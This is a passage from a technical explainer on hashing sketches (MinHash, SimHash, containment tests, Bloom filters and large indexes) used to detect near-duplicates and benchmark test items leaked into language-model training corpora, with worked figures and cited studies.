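A developer can use a looser banding if an exact check then removes the false candidates. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliWeb v1*, used 16 bands of four values to find near-duplicates in a Somali corpus of about 1.1 million documents. By the formula, this setting proposes 64% of pairs at J = 0.5 and misses about one in 5,000 at J = 0.8. Dahir then computed the exact similarity of every candidate pair and kept the pairs at 0.8 or above. The step took five minutes on a laptop and removed 113,896 documents.

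The check requires the original texts or their full sets of shingles. If a developer has kept only the signatures, comparing all 112 values is a partial substitute. This estimate of J has a standard deviation of 0.04 at J = 0.8, so it can remove most pairs at 0.6 but not those at 0.75. Neither check can find a leak that hashing did not select as a candidate.

### SimHash: keeping only the signs

SimHash applies the same principle to cosine similarity. Charikar takes the dot product of a text's vector and a random vector with normally distributed entries, then records 1 if the product is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. Repeating this with 64 random vectors gives a 64-bit signature.

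For two texts whose vectors form an angle θ, each bit agrees with probability

Pr[bits agree] = 1 − θ/π

Both text vectors lie in a plane that each random vector divides along a line through the origin, with bit 1 on one side and bit 0 on the other. All directions of the line are equally likely. The two texts get different bits only if the line passes between their vectors, which happens for a fraction θ/π of the possible directions.

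Texts A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so about 77% of their bits should agree. Texts with no shingles in common have perpendicular vectors, so about half of their bits should agree by chance. To estimate the cosine from two signatures, a program multiplies the share of differing bits by π and takes the cosine of the result.

The dot products are random projections, which random indexing already computes. A program adds up the index vectors of a text's shingles as before, then keeps only the sign of each entry in the sum. This discards the vector's scale, which doesn't affect the angle.

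### Finding a near match among 8 billion fingerprints

Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, tested SimHash on 8 billion web pages at Google to help a crawler recognise near-duplicates of pages it had already seen. Their program hashes each feature of a page, such as a word or phrase, to 64 bits. It keeps a running total for each of the 64 bit positions, adding the feature's weight if the bit is 1 and subtracting it if the bit is 0. The signs of the 64 totals form the page's fingerprint. Each feature therefore has an index vector of 64 entries, all +1 or −1.

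Two pages counted as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. Manku and colleagues chose this limit after labelling sampled pairs by hand, and precision and recall at that limit were both near 0.75. True recall is probably lower, because the sample contained only pairs that differed in one to ten bits and so left out any near-duplicates further apart.

A limit of three differing bits out of 64 is strict. It corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, or a cosine of 0.99, which suits pages that differ only in an advertisement or a timestamp. If shingles were the features, A and B would differ in about 15 bits, and the chance of their differing in three or fewer would be about 1 in 16,000.

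Even with a limit of three differing bits, trying every possible variant of each new page's fingerprint would be too slow, because there are 41,664 ways to change exactly three of 64 bits. Splitting the fingerprint into four blocks of 16 bits makes the lookup fast. Three differing bits can touch at most three blocks, so at least one block must match exactly. The program keeps four copies of the list of fingerprints, each sorted by a different block. It looks up the new fingerprint in each copy, retrieves the entries with the same 16 bits in that block, and counts how many of the other 48 bits differ.

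With 8 billion fingerprints, each lookup retrieves about 122,000 entries. Using more blocks reduces this number by letting a lookup require more bits to match. If we use six blocks, two fingerprints that differ in three bits still match in at least three blocks. There are 20 ways to choose three blocks out of six, so the program needs 20 sorted copies, but each lookup matches at least 31 bits and retrieves about four entries.

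| Sorted copies | Bits that must match exactly | Entries per lookup | Entries in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 122,000 | 488,000 |
| 10 | at least 25 | up to 238 | up to 2,380 |
| 16 | 28 | 30 | 480 |
| 20 | at least 31 | up to 4 | up to 75 |

These figures assume that fingerprints are spread evenly, but in practice some are much more common than others because many sites have similar login and error pages. Manku and colleagues give numbers about twice as high because they write 8 billion as 2³⁴, which is about 17 billion.

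The blocks work much like the bands of MinHash, except that this lookup finds every fingerprint within three bits of the query's, while banding can miss a similar pair by chance. The lookup misses a near copy only if its fingerprint differs in more than three bits.

### Building signatures from a stream

The standard way to compute SimHash is to collect a full table of counts and then multiply it by a stored random matrix. In *Online Generation of Locality Sensitive Hash Signatures*, Van Durme and Lall (2010) showed how to avoid needing either the full table or the stored matrix by combining incremental random projection with LSH.

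They built signatures for words from the features around them, but the same procedure works for documents and their shingles. For a signature of d bits, the program keeps d running sums per document, all starting at zero. It also has a pool P of random numbers from a normal distribution and d hash functions h₁, …, h_d, each of which maps a shingle to a position in the pool. Whenever shingle f occurs in document D, the program updates every sum:

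H[D][j] ← H[D][j] + P[h_j(f)], for j = 1, …, d

To compute the signature, the program sets bit j to 1 if H[D][j] is positive and to 0 otherwise. Computing it doesn't change the sums, so the program can continue adding text afterwards.

Storing 256 random numbers for each of the experiment's roughly 2.5 million features would have taken 2.5 gigabytes, while a pool of 10,000 numbers takes 40 kilobytes. Many features have to share numbers, but two features would be confused with each other only if they were assigned the same numbers under nearly all the hash functions. Van Durme and Lall found that even a pool of 100 gave reasonable results, and that 10,000 was enough.

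They tested the method on 773 million words of *New York Times* articles. For 50,000 random pairs of words, they compared the true cosine with the cosines estimated from the method's signatures and from signatures computed the standard way.

| Signature length in bits | Mean error, streaming | Mean error, offline |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 32 | 0.211 | 0.210 |
| 64 | 0.149 | 0.151 |
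| 128 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| 256 | 0.077 | 0.076 |

The two versions differ by at most about 0.002, so streaming and the shared pool barely reduce accuracy. The number of bits matters much more. Quadrupling it roughly halves the error, as we would expect from averaging independent bits.

The error of 0.077 for 256 bits is large because random pairs of words mostly have little in common, and SimHash is least accurate for such pairs. The collision formula gives a mean error of about 0.078 for perpendicular vectors and 0.024 for vectors with a cosine of 0.9, so SimHash measures near copies more accurately than the table suggests.

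As with random indexing, machines that use the same seed can add their sums, but only before reducing them to signs, because a bit of 1 could come from a sum of 0.1 or 1,000. The program therefore has to store the sum for each bit, usually as a 32-bit number, while a document is still growing, so a 256-bit signature takes up 1,024 bytes instead of 32. This extra storage matters more for a site or an author whose text arrives over months than for a web page that arrives whole, since the program can discard the sums at the end of the page.

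In a follow-up, *Efficient Online Locality Sensitive Hashing via Reservoir Counting*, Van Durme and Lall (2011) replaced the normally distributed numbers with −1, 0 and +1, with half the entries zero. This makes the method very close to random indexing. They also replaced the exact sums with small approximate counters, since only the sign of each sum matters. With longer signatures to make up for the added errors, accuracy was similar, often with half the memory.

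### MinHash or SimHash?

Manku and colleagues chose SimHash mainly because its fingerprints are small. A MinHash value usually takes 32 or 64 bits, while SimHash produces single bits. But *b-Bit Minwise Hashing* shows that a program can keep just the lowest bit of each MinHash value. The lowest bits always agree when the full values do, and about half the time when they don't. The probability of agreement is therefore about (1 + J)/2, so we can estimate J from how often the bits agree. At J = 0.5, the variance is three times as high as with full values, so we need three times as many values for the same accuracy. Each takes one bit instead of 64, so the signature is still about 21 times smaller.

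The following table uses the variance formulas to show how many bits per text each method needs to estimate J with a standard deviation of 0.05 when the two texts are of equal size.

| Method | J = 0.1 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash, 64 bits per value | 2,304 | 6,400 | 4,096 |
| MinHash, 1 bit per value | 396 | 300 | 144 |
| SimHash | 345 | 544 | 279 |

SimHash does far better than MinHash when MinHash stores full hash values, but one-bit MinHash needs only about half as many bits as SimHash for similar texts. At J = 0.1, SimHash is slightly ahead. *b-Bit Minwise Hashing* likewise reports that its method outperforms sign projections unless similarity is very low. *In Defense of MinHash Over SimHash* (Shrivastava, 2014) goes further, concluding that MinHash "virtually always" wins on data that record only the presence or absence of features, even when cosine similarity is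 the measure.

The saving helps more with estimating similarity than with finding candidates. Unrelated texts agree on half of their one-bit values, so a band of eight would match by chance for one unrelated pair in 256. Bands of single bits therefore need to be much longer than bands of full hash values, whichever method produces the bits.

An earlier comparison favoured SimHash. Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, ran SimHash and MinHash on 1.6 billion web pages with 48 bytes per page, and set the SimHash threshold so that both found roughly the same number of correct pairs. In a sample judged by humans, precision was 0.50 for SimHash and 0.38 for MinHash. Combining the two raised precision to 0.79, with 79% of the recall of the individual methods.

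This doesn't contradict the later results, because Henzinger compared two complete systems. The MinHash system used runs of eight words and ignored repetition, while the SimHash system used single words and counted how often each occurred. Henzinger also judged accuracy differently, counting a pair as correct if a person considered the pages near-duplicates, whatever their Jaccard similarity.

Most of the errors came from pages on the same site that shared a template and differed in their main content. In one genetics database, for example, pages of 200 to 400 words differed only in 10 to 30 consecutive words. An exact Jaccard check wouldn't have removed many of these pairs. If two 300-word pages differ in 20 consecutive words, they still share 266 of 320 distinct eight-word shingles, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.83. The same could happen on a quiz site where every page has the same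 long template and a different question, so a page with a leaked test item would match all the others.

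## Can these sketches find a short question inside a long page?

Pages with the same template can look alike even when their questions differ. A page can also quote a test question word for word and look very different from it if the rest of the page is about something else. Suppose a 1,000-word page quotes a 50-word question in full and repeats no phrases. The question has 46 five-word shingles and the page has 996. All 46 appear in the page, so containment is 1, but the Jaccard similarity is only 46/996, or about 0.046.

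MinHash banding selects pairs by their Jaccard similarity, so it will almost never propose this page. With 14 bands of eight values, the chance that the question and the page become a candidate pair is about 3 in 10 billion. Much shorter pages cause trouble too:

| Words on the page | Containment | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.82 | 96% |
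| 75 | 1 | 0.65 | 36% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 4% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.046 | 3 in 10 billion |

When 25 words of other text surround the question, a miss is more likely than a match. Most web pages have far more surrounding text. In the German academic corpus that Idahl and colleagues built, the median web page has 337 tokens and the median PDF has 1,292. Passages as long as our question do recur in training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus.

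Looser bands don't solve the problem. If one matching value out of 15 is enough to make a page a candidate, the 1,000-word page has a 51% chance of becoming one. But a page with a Jaccard similarity of 0.01 to the question has a 14% chance, so a corpus of 10 billion such pages would produce 1.4 billion candidates for one question.

A program that knows how many shingles each text has can convert an estimate of Jaccard similarity into an estimate of containment. But with 112 MinHash values, the standard deviation of the containment estimate is about 0.4. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,000 values, which at 64 bits each take up 16 kilobytes, more than the page's roughly 6 kilobytes of text.

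### Dilution in a projected vector

Random projection roughly preserves cosine similarity, which is also low when a short question sits in a long page. The cosine between the question and the page is 46/√(46 × 996), or 0.21. In a 64-bit SimHash fingerprint, about 36 bits should agree, compared with 32 for texts with nothing in common. Chance typically shifts this count by four bits, so the fingerprint can't distinguish a page that contains the question from an unrelated one.

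The unscaled vectors of random indexing also give an estimate of the number of shared shingles. With vectors of 10,000 numbers, the estimate for our page is 46 with a standard deviation of 2.2. For a page that shares no shingles with the question, it is 0 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the leak is easy to see.

However, this requires comparing every question with every page's vector, and a vector of 10,000 one-byte numbers takes up more space than the page's text. Vectors of 1,105 numbers would save space, but the estimated number of shared shingles would have a standard deviation of about 6.5. A cutoff of 23 shared shingles would produce almost two million false matches per question among 10 billion unrelated pages of this length. The error also grows with the square root of the page's length, so for a document of 100,000 words, the standard deviation is about 21 even with 10,000 numbers.

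### Cutting the page into windows

A program can compute a signature for each short stretch of the page instead of one for the whole page. Cutting a 1,000-word page into 50-word windows that start every 25 words gives 39 overlapping windows, but the question will rarely line up exactly with one of them.

In the worst case, the question starts 12 words after the start of one window and 13 words before the start of the next. The nearer window contains 38 of the question's words and so 34 of its shingles. The question and this window have 58 distinct shingles between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 34/58, or 0.59, and the pair has an 18% chance of becoming a candidate. The other window adds a chance of about 13%, so the program misses the question at least 70% of the time. Averaged over all possible positions, the nearest window alone catches the question about 70% of the time.

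A smaller step improves the worst case but requires more windows. The chances in this table are for the nearest window only.

| Step in words | Windows per 1,000-word page | Worst-case Jaccard similarity | Worst-case chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39 | 0.59 | 18% |
| 10 | 96 | 0.80 | 93% |
| 5 | 191 | 0.92 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 951 | 1 | 100% |

A step of 5 would be a good compromise if it didn't need so much storage. A signature of 112 values at 64 bits each takes 896 bytes, so the 191 signatures for a page with 6 kilobytes of text take 171 kilobytes. Keeping only one 64-bit hash per band reduces this to 21 kilobytes, which is still more than three times the size of the page.

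The windows also have to be about as long as the question. A 25-word question inside a 50-word window has a Jaccard similarity of 0.46 with that window, and the chance of finding it is under 3%. For a 100-word question, the chance is about 4% for each 50-word window inside it. Benchmarks contain items of many lengths, so a program needs several sets of windows, each with its own storage.

Small edits add to the loss from misalignment. Changing one word in the middle of our question stops five shingles from matching. At a step of 5, this lowers the worst-case Jaccard similarity from 0.92 to 0.74 and the chance of catching the question to 72%.

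### Near-duplicate text alignment

A program can index every possible stretch of the page instead of choosing windows in advance. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding every run of tokens in a collection whose estimated similarity to a query reaches a chosen threshold. It lists detecting test-set leaks as one use.

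A page of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 such runs, far too many to store a signature for each. But neighbouring runs usually have the same MinHash value, because adding one more token rarely changes the smallest hash value in a run. The program can therefore store one record for a whole group of runs. Peng, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation*, do this as follows for each hash function:

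1. Find the token with the smallest hash value in the text.
2. Store one record for all the runs that include this token, since they all have its hash value as their minimum.
3. Do the same for the text to the left of the token and for the text to its right.
4. Stop when a piece is shorter than a minimum length t.

Their example is a text of 17 tokens with t = 5. The algorithm produces five records.

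| Piece of text | Smallest hash value | Runs of at least five tokens in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–17 | 10, at token 13 | 55 |
| Tokens 1–12 | 20, at token 6 | 32 |
| Tokens 1–5 | 30, at token 1 | 1 |
| Tokens 7–12 | 33, at token 7 | 2 |
| Tokens 8–12 | 40, at token 8 | 1 |

Each of the 91 runs of at least five tokens belongs to exactly one of these five records. Peng and colleagues prove that a text of n distinct tokens produces 2(n + 1)/(t + 1) − 1 records on average, which is 5 in this example. For a page of 1,000 tokens and t = 50, the average is 38 records per hash function. Sliding windows at a step of 25 would number about the same, but the records cover every starting point and every length from 50 tokens up.

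To search for a question, the program computes the question's MinHash values and retrieves the records with the same values. It then reports every run that appears in enough of those records. With 64 hash functions and a threshold of 0.8, a run has to appear in at least 52. An exact copy of at least t tokens appears in all 64, wherever it is on the page.

The method solves the alignment problem, but its index can be larger than the corpus itself. For the Pile, a training corpus of 825 gigabytes, Peng and colleagues needed about 100 gigabytes per hash function at t = 100, so 32 functions would take 3.2 terabytes, or about four times the size of the corpus. Setting t = 50 to find shorter questions would roughly double the index size. Search time also grows in proportion to the corpus.

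Peng and colleagues also compare sets of single tokens, which ignores word order and lets common words count as much as rare ones. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to weighted tokens. Their version has no minimum length, so it needs far more records. In their experiments, they counted about 64,000 records for a text of 1,000 tokens with 64 hash functions and no frequency weights, and up to 89,000 with weights that rise with a token's frequency. These records take up over a megabyte for a page of a few kilobytes. They also cite an unweighted method that needs less storage, because its storage grows with the number of tokens plus the number of hash functions rather than with their product.

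### Testing for containment directly

If a developer already has the test items, a program can measure containment without windows. It uses the same kind of lookup table as a search for exact runs of words, but counts how many distinct shingles of each item appear on a page. Other text on the page doesn't affect this count.

Reflection, which developed the Beam model, chose this approach for that reason. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, its pipeline removes a training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token shingles of any test item. Reflection chose these settings after experiments on both precision and recall. A 50-token question has 38 such shingles, so the rule requires 12 matches, and an unbroken run of 24 matching tokens is enough.

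Long shingles make this test sensitive to scattered edits. If someone changes the 13th, 26th and 39th tokens of the question, no run of 13 unchanged tokens remains and containment falls to 0. With five-token shingles, containment would still be 31/46, or 67%, but short shingles match unrelated text more often. Missing edited copies matters because a near copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, according to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024). The paper also reports that deduplication leaves many near copies in real data.

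A Polish corpus shows what a containment test can find after MinHash has already run. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected 298,102 documents from 1800 to 1918, most of them scanned issues of periodicals. Kocur removed 418 near-duplicates using MinHash over five-word shingles, with eight bands of eight values and a Jaccard cutoff of 0.8. After excluding documents for other reasons, such as signs of a later date, Kocur set aside a random 1% of the rest, or 2,944 documents, to test the models.

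For each of these documents, Kocur measured containment, the share of its shingles that occurred anywhere in the training documents. Containment was 0.9 or more for 51 of them, including newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued twice, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, and books that two libraries had scanned separately. Kocur moved every document with a containment of at least 0.5 back to the training data and repeated the test, since the returned documents could now match others in the test set. After three rounds, Kocur had moved back 180 documents, about 6% of the sample.

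This shows that a corpus can pass a Jaccard filter and still have substantial overlap between training and test data. It doesn't show how much of that overlap consisted of short texts inside long ones. The newspaper issues at 0.75 were whole-document near-duplicates that fell just below the cutoff. Kocur also counted shingles from anywhere in the training data, so a document could reach 0.5 by sharing different passages with many other documents. Beam's rule is stricter in this respect because all the matching shingles must come from one document.

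### Very short questions and stock phrases

Containment is least reliable for short items. The invented multiple-choice stem (the question without its answer options) "Which of the following is an example of a renewable resource?" has 11 words and seven five-word shingles. Five of these, from "which of the following is" to "is an example of a", could come from a quiz on any subject. An unrelated page with the question "Which of the following is an example of a mammal?" therefore contains 71% of the stem's shingles.

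Adding the answer options helps only a little. With "coal, wind, natural gas, oil", the item has 12 shingles, and the five stock ones still make up 42%, so a containment cutoff of 30% would flag the quiz about mammals. If a website lists the options in a different order or puts letters before them, a real copy also loses some of the shingles that distinguish it.

Requiring longer matches reduces false alarms but leaves many short questions unchecked. The stem above, for example, has no run of 13 words. Peng and colleagues set a minimum length because very short matches are "often irrelevant noise", which is reasonable for their study of memorised passages. Short text is harder to ignore in a search for test items, but lowering the minimum from 50 to 10 tokens raises the average number of records per hash function from 38 to 181 for a page of 1,000 tokens.

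Raising the containment cutoff has a similar drawback. A 12-word question has eight five-word shingles, and changing one word in the middle removes five of them. The edited copy then contains 3/8, or 38%, of the original's shingles. The unrelated quiz page contains 71%, so any cutoff low enough to catch the edited copy would also flag a page like that.

Longer matches can also consist of stock text. Peng and colleagues print two example matches from the Pile, a software licence and the heading of a court opinion. The headings are nearly identical, but the defendants' names and case numbers differ.

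Giving rare words more weight deals with part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues compare the sentence "I read about Einstein in a book" with one about studying Einstein through a book and another about roaming in a castle. When every word counts equally, both have a Jaccard similarity of 4/9 with the first sentence. With tf-idf weights, the similarity stays at about 0.5 for the Einstein sentence and drops to nearly zero for the castle sentence. Some decontamination tools, such as decon, also score matches by how rare their n-grams are.

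As with random indexing, such weights depend on the corpus and become outdated as it grows. They also can't help when every phrase in a question is common, as in "Where do you buy vegetables?", the test item that Xu and colleagues found in an unrelated dialogue.

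## Should the corpus or the benchmark be sketched, and what does each cost?

The lookup table in a containment test holds only the test items' shingles, so its size depends on the benchmark, not the corpus. A developer can instead sketch the corpus once and look up each new benchmark's test items in the saved sketch, but that sketch grows with the corpus, which is far larger than any benchmark.

### Reading the corpus past the benchmark

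Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessMathBench-XL*, built a benchmark of 4,027 problems from 836 research papers on wireless communication. The papers came from arXiv, a public repository that many training corpora include, so the problems' source text could easily have leaked. They checked the problems against RedPajama-arXiv, a corpus of about 1.6 million papers that ends in March 2023, as follows:

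1. Convert each problem to lower case, strip the typesetting commands, and cut it into runs of 13 words.
2. Hash each run to 64 bits and store the hash in a table, along with the numbers of the problems that contain it. This gave about 311,000 entries.
3. Read the corpus, treat its text in the same way, and look up every run of 13 words. Each match adds one to the hit count of the problems concerned.

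One workstation looked up 12.9 billion runs with 16 parallel workers and about 6 GB of memory. The 311,000 hashes take up only 2.5 MB, so most of that memory must be overhead.

The program checked a different corpus of 3 billion runs in 412 seconds, about 7.3 million per second. At that speed, a corpus of 10 trillion words would take 16 days on one machine of the same kind, or about four hours on a hundred. That is fast enough for a developer who still has the text to reread it for every batch of new benchmarks.

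The check found no hits for 95.7% of the problems. The hits on the others are weak evidence of a leak. Papers published after March 2023 can't have contributed their own text to the corpus, yet the check flagged 3.1% of the test problems from these later papers, compared with 5.6% from older ones. At these rates, about 18 of the 30 flagged problems in the 800-problem test set came from the later papers. The matches were often standard notation, such as the usual definition of a graph. With runs of eight words, the check flagged 64.5% of the problems from the later papers.

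Removing the 30 flagged problems changed every model's score by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence about the effect of contamination, because 30 problems out of 800 could have raised the strongest models' scores by at most about half a point.

### Bloom filters

Outside researchers who never had the corpus can't reread it, and neither can developers who have deleted it. A searchable copy such as Xu and colleagues' index would help, but it takes up at least a quarter as much space as the text, and users could recover whole documents by extending their queries a little at a time. A Bloom filter is much smaller and records only that certain strings occurred.

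The filter is an array of m bits, all 0 at first, with k hash functions. To add a string, a program hashes it with each function and sets the k resulting positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks the string's k positions. If any is 0, the string is not in the set. If all are 1, the string is probably in the set, but other strings may have set those bits.

The false-positive rate follows in three steps:

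1. A single hash leaves a given bit untouched with probability 1 − 1/m.
2. After n strings, the bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), or about e^(−kn/m).
3. All k positions of an absent string are 1 with probability f ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

For a given size, the best choice is k = (m/n) ln 2, which leaves about half the bits at 1. The filter then needs

m/n ≈ 1.44 log₂(1/f)

bits per string. A false-positive rate of 0.1% takes 14.4 bits per string and ten hash functions. Each further tenfold reduction adds 4.8 bits.

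Splitting 800 GB of program code into consecutive, non-overlapping strings of 50 characters gives 16 billion strings. At 14.4 bits per string, the filter takes up about 29 GB. Storing a string starting at every character would take 50 times as much space, more than the code itself.

### Data Portraits

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) proposed that developers publish such filters with their models, and built one for the Pile and one for the code used to train StarCoder, an open code-writing model. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that the code filter is 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data and close to the estimate above.

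Their program cuts each document into consecutive strings of 50 characters and adds each to the filter. To check a query, it looks up every run of 50 characters in it, whatever the starting point. A copied passage of at least 99 characters always contains one whole stored string, so the lookup always finds it. A shorter passage may fall across a boundary and contain no whole stored string. The baker problem from the first section (text A) has 69 characters and therefore 20 runs of 50, so a verbatim copy contains a whole stored string only 40% of the time. If five pages quote the problem at unrelated positions, the chance of finding at least one copy rises to 92%.

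A single hit isn't strong evidence. A question of 200 characters contains 151 overlapping runs of 50 characters, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per run, the question has a 14% chance of at least one false hit. Among 10,000 such questions, about 1,400 would have one. Marone and Van Durme therefore look for chains, which are hits exactly 50 characters apart. A real copy of the 200-character question produces a chain of at least three hits. False hits alone would form a chain of two or more in only about one such question in 10,000.

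They tested this on passages from the Pile and on newspaper articles published three years after the Pile was made. Requiring a chain to cover over 90% of the query separated the two groups perfectly, and none of the newspaper text produced a chain. Each query took 0.015 seconds. They also looked up machine translation test sets and found that the Pile contained an entire document from a 2020 English-Inuktitut test set.

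The filter gives outsiders some access to the corpus without revealing its text. If it stored every run of 50 characters, someone who knew one passage could recover the rest by guessing one character at a time. It instead stores strings laid end to end, so they would have to guess the next 50 characters at once. Outsiders still have to trust that the developer put the whole corpus into the filter.

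Short items are a problem in practice. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a later filter of about 70 GB, for a dataset four times as large, that finds only exact matches for long strings. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used this filter to check whether single lines of code, in buggy and corrected versions, were in the training data. Because the lines were short, they padded them to 99 characters with the surrounding code. Padding works for code from a known file, but a test question may have different surrounding text on every page that quotes it.

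The filter can also miss edited copies. Fifty characters are about eight words, so a copy with a change every eight words or so produces no hits. The filter doesn't record which document a string came from, either.

### Keeping a MinHash index up to date

To find near copies, we can store MinHash bands instead of exact strings. If we use 14 bands of eight values and hash each band to a 64-bit key, each document takes 112 bytes. Ten billion documents then take 1.12 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

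*LSHBloom* estimates that a conventional LSH index of five billion documents would take up 277 terabytes, and proposes replacing it with a Bloom filter for each band. On 39 million academic papers, the filters used one-eighteenth of the disk space. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per band, a filter needs 24 bits per key, so 14 filters for 10 billion documents would take up about 420 GB.

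The size of a Bloom filter has to be chosen before the corpus has finished growing. If these filters receive twice as many documents as planned, the false-positive rate per band rises from 0.001% to about 0.9%. With 14 bands, about 12% of test items with no near copy in the corpus would then match. A document also can't be removed from the filters, because other documents may share its bits.

*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) avoids these problems by storing the keys themselves. The corpus arrives in releases, such as successive web crawls, and PUFFER writes one sorted list of keys to disk for each release and each band. It looks up a new document by binary search, which finds a key among 10 billion in about 34 steps. But it has to search every list, so lookups slow down as releases accumulate. To keep the number of lists small, PUFFER merges every four lists of the same level into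 one. In one test, merging 64 lists totaling two billion keys took 67 seconds and made lookups about 18 times faster.

Merging doesn't change the result of any lookup, so PUFFER has the same recall as ordinary banding. With the 16 bands of eight values used in its tests, recall is 95% for a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and 21% for text A and its lightly edited copy (text B). To withdraw a release, PUFFER deletes its list or rebuilds the merged lists that contain it. This requires a second copy of the keys, doubling the storage.

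In a test with artificial keys, PUFFER indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours on a single process, 11 times faster than LSHBloom. That time excludes computing the signatures, which is the slower part. For the systems compared with PUFFER, computing signatures took about 10,500 seconds per 25 million documents, or 117 hours for a billion. On real text, eight machines took about five hours to process 2.5 billion documents from start to finish.

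PUFFER is designed to remove duplicates, but it can look up a test item like any other new document. The lookup returns only a yes or no, because the lists don't record which document a key came from. This makes matches hard to confirm, which matters because many pairs that share a band are less similar than intended. Adding a five-byte document number to each key would raise total storage for 14 bands and 10 billion documents from 1.1 to 1.8 terabytes. A developer could then retrieve the matching document and check it, if it still exists.

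### Searching a graph of documents

*FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bands with a graph in which each document is linked to up to 128 similar documents. A search starts at one document and repeatedly moves to linked documents that are closer to the query. Sparse upper layers with long links help it reach the right region quickly. Limiting the number of documents examined keeps the search fast as the corpus grows, but the search can miss a match.

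The search works poorly if it compares MinHash signatures directly. Most pairs of documents agree on few or none of their 112 values, so many neighbours get the same score and the search has no basis for choosing among them. FOLD therefore converts each signature to a bitmap of 4,096 bits. It divides each MinHash value by 4,096 and sets the bit given by the remainder. The Jaccard similarity of two bitmaps is close to that of the signatures, but unrelated documents now share about three bits by chance, which breaks many of the ties.

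On four collections of about 30 million documents, FOLD processed 220 to 551 documents per second on a 32-core machine. It found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that a conventional MinHash pipeline found, while a graph that used plain MinHash similarity found 10% to 82% of them. True recall is lower than these figures, because the conventional pipeline found only 92% of the duplicates in a smaller sample that Bore and colleagues checked exhaustively. Multiplying the two rates gives a recall of about 89% for their web collection, or somewhat more if FOLD finds duplicates that the pipeline misses.

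Looking up 10,000 test items would take a few seconds, but building the graph for 10 billion documents would take 210 days on one machine, at 551 documents per second. The graph also has to stay in memory. FOLD's code was not yet public, so Yang and colleagues measured a similar graph, which used about 1.6 kilobytes per document. At that size, 10 billion documents would need 16 terabytes.

The table compares the storage for 10 billion pages of 1,000 words, or about 60 terabytes of text.

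| What the developer keeps | Bytes per page | Total | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter of 50-character strings, 0.1% false positives | 216 | 2.2 TB | Exact passages of 99 characters or more |
| Bloom filters of 14 band keys | 42 | 0.4 TB | Near copies of whole pages |
| Sorted lists of 14 band keys | 112 | 1.1 TB | Near copies of whole pages |
| Sorted lists with document numbers | 182 | 1.8 TB | Near copies of whole pages, and where they are |
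| Graph of bitmaps, in memory | 1,600 | 16 TB | Near copies of whole pages, and where they are |
| Sorted band keys for 50-word windows, one every five words | 21,392 | 214 TB | Near copies of passages of about 50 words |

The small MinHash indexes cover whole pages, so they will almost always miss a short question inside a long page. The windowed index in the last row could find it, but a developer with that much space could store the text itself instead. The Bloom filter of strings finds short passages in long pages if the copy is exact.

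### Sketches that store no documents

The indexes in the table all store something for every page, so they grow in proportion to the corpus. *Sub-linear Memory Sketches for Near Neighbor Search on Streaming Data* (Coleman, Baraniuk and Shrivastava, 2020) describes a sketch that consists only of counters and can grow more slowly than the corpus.

The basic unit is an array of counters. For each document, the program computes K MinHash values, combines them into one position in the array, and adds 1 to the counter there. To check a test item, it computes the item's position and reads the counter. On average, the count is the sum of J^K over all documents, where J is a document's Jaccard similarity to the item. An exact copy adds 1, but many slightly similar documents can together add just as much. A single summed vector has the same limitation.

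To find the document responsible, the program randomly divides the documents into groups several times, keeping separate counters for each group. A close copy raises the count of its own group in every division, so the program scores each document by the lowest count among its groups. It reports the highest-scoring documents by number, since the sketch doesn't contain any text.

Coleman and colleagues tested this on a social network of 107,614 users, treating each user's connections as a set. With a sketch one-twentieth the size of the data, they found over 85% of the neighbours with a similarity above 0.9. For 80% recall, the sketch needed 6 megabytes, while random projection needed 60.

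The theory requires queries to be stable, meaning that the nearest neighbour stands out clearly from everything else. A query is unstable if most documents are almost as close to it as the nearest one. For N documents, the sketch needs on the order of N^b log³N bits. When we want only the single nearest neighbour,

b = (6|log p₁| + 2 log r) / log(1/Δ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the item and its nearest neighbour agree on one hash value, r is the number of possible hash values, and Δ is the same probability for the second-nearest document, divided by p₁. The sketch grows more slowly than the corpus only if b is below 1.

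This condition is hard to meet for text. If the corpus contains an exact copy of the item, p₁ is 1, so b is below 1 only when Δ is below 1/r². But when a hash has r possible values, two unrelated texts get the same value by chance about 1/r of the time. Δ therefore can't be much below 1/r, which makes b at least about 2. The formula covers the worst case, in which all other documents are equally similar to the item. The sketch did better than that in the social-network test, but the theory gives no reason to expect savings on a web corpus.

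A training corpus is also much larger than the social network. Users in the network had an average similarity of 0.002, so the whole network added about 216 to the counts for a query when K was 1. Spread over 1,000 groups, that is about 0.2 per group, well below the 1 that an exact copy adds. At the same average similarity, a corpus of 10 billion documents would add 20 million, or 20,000 per group.

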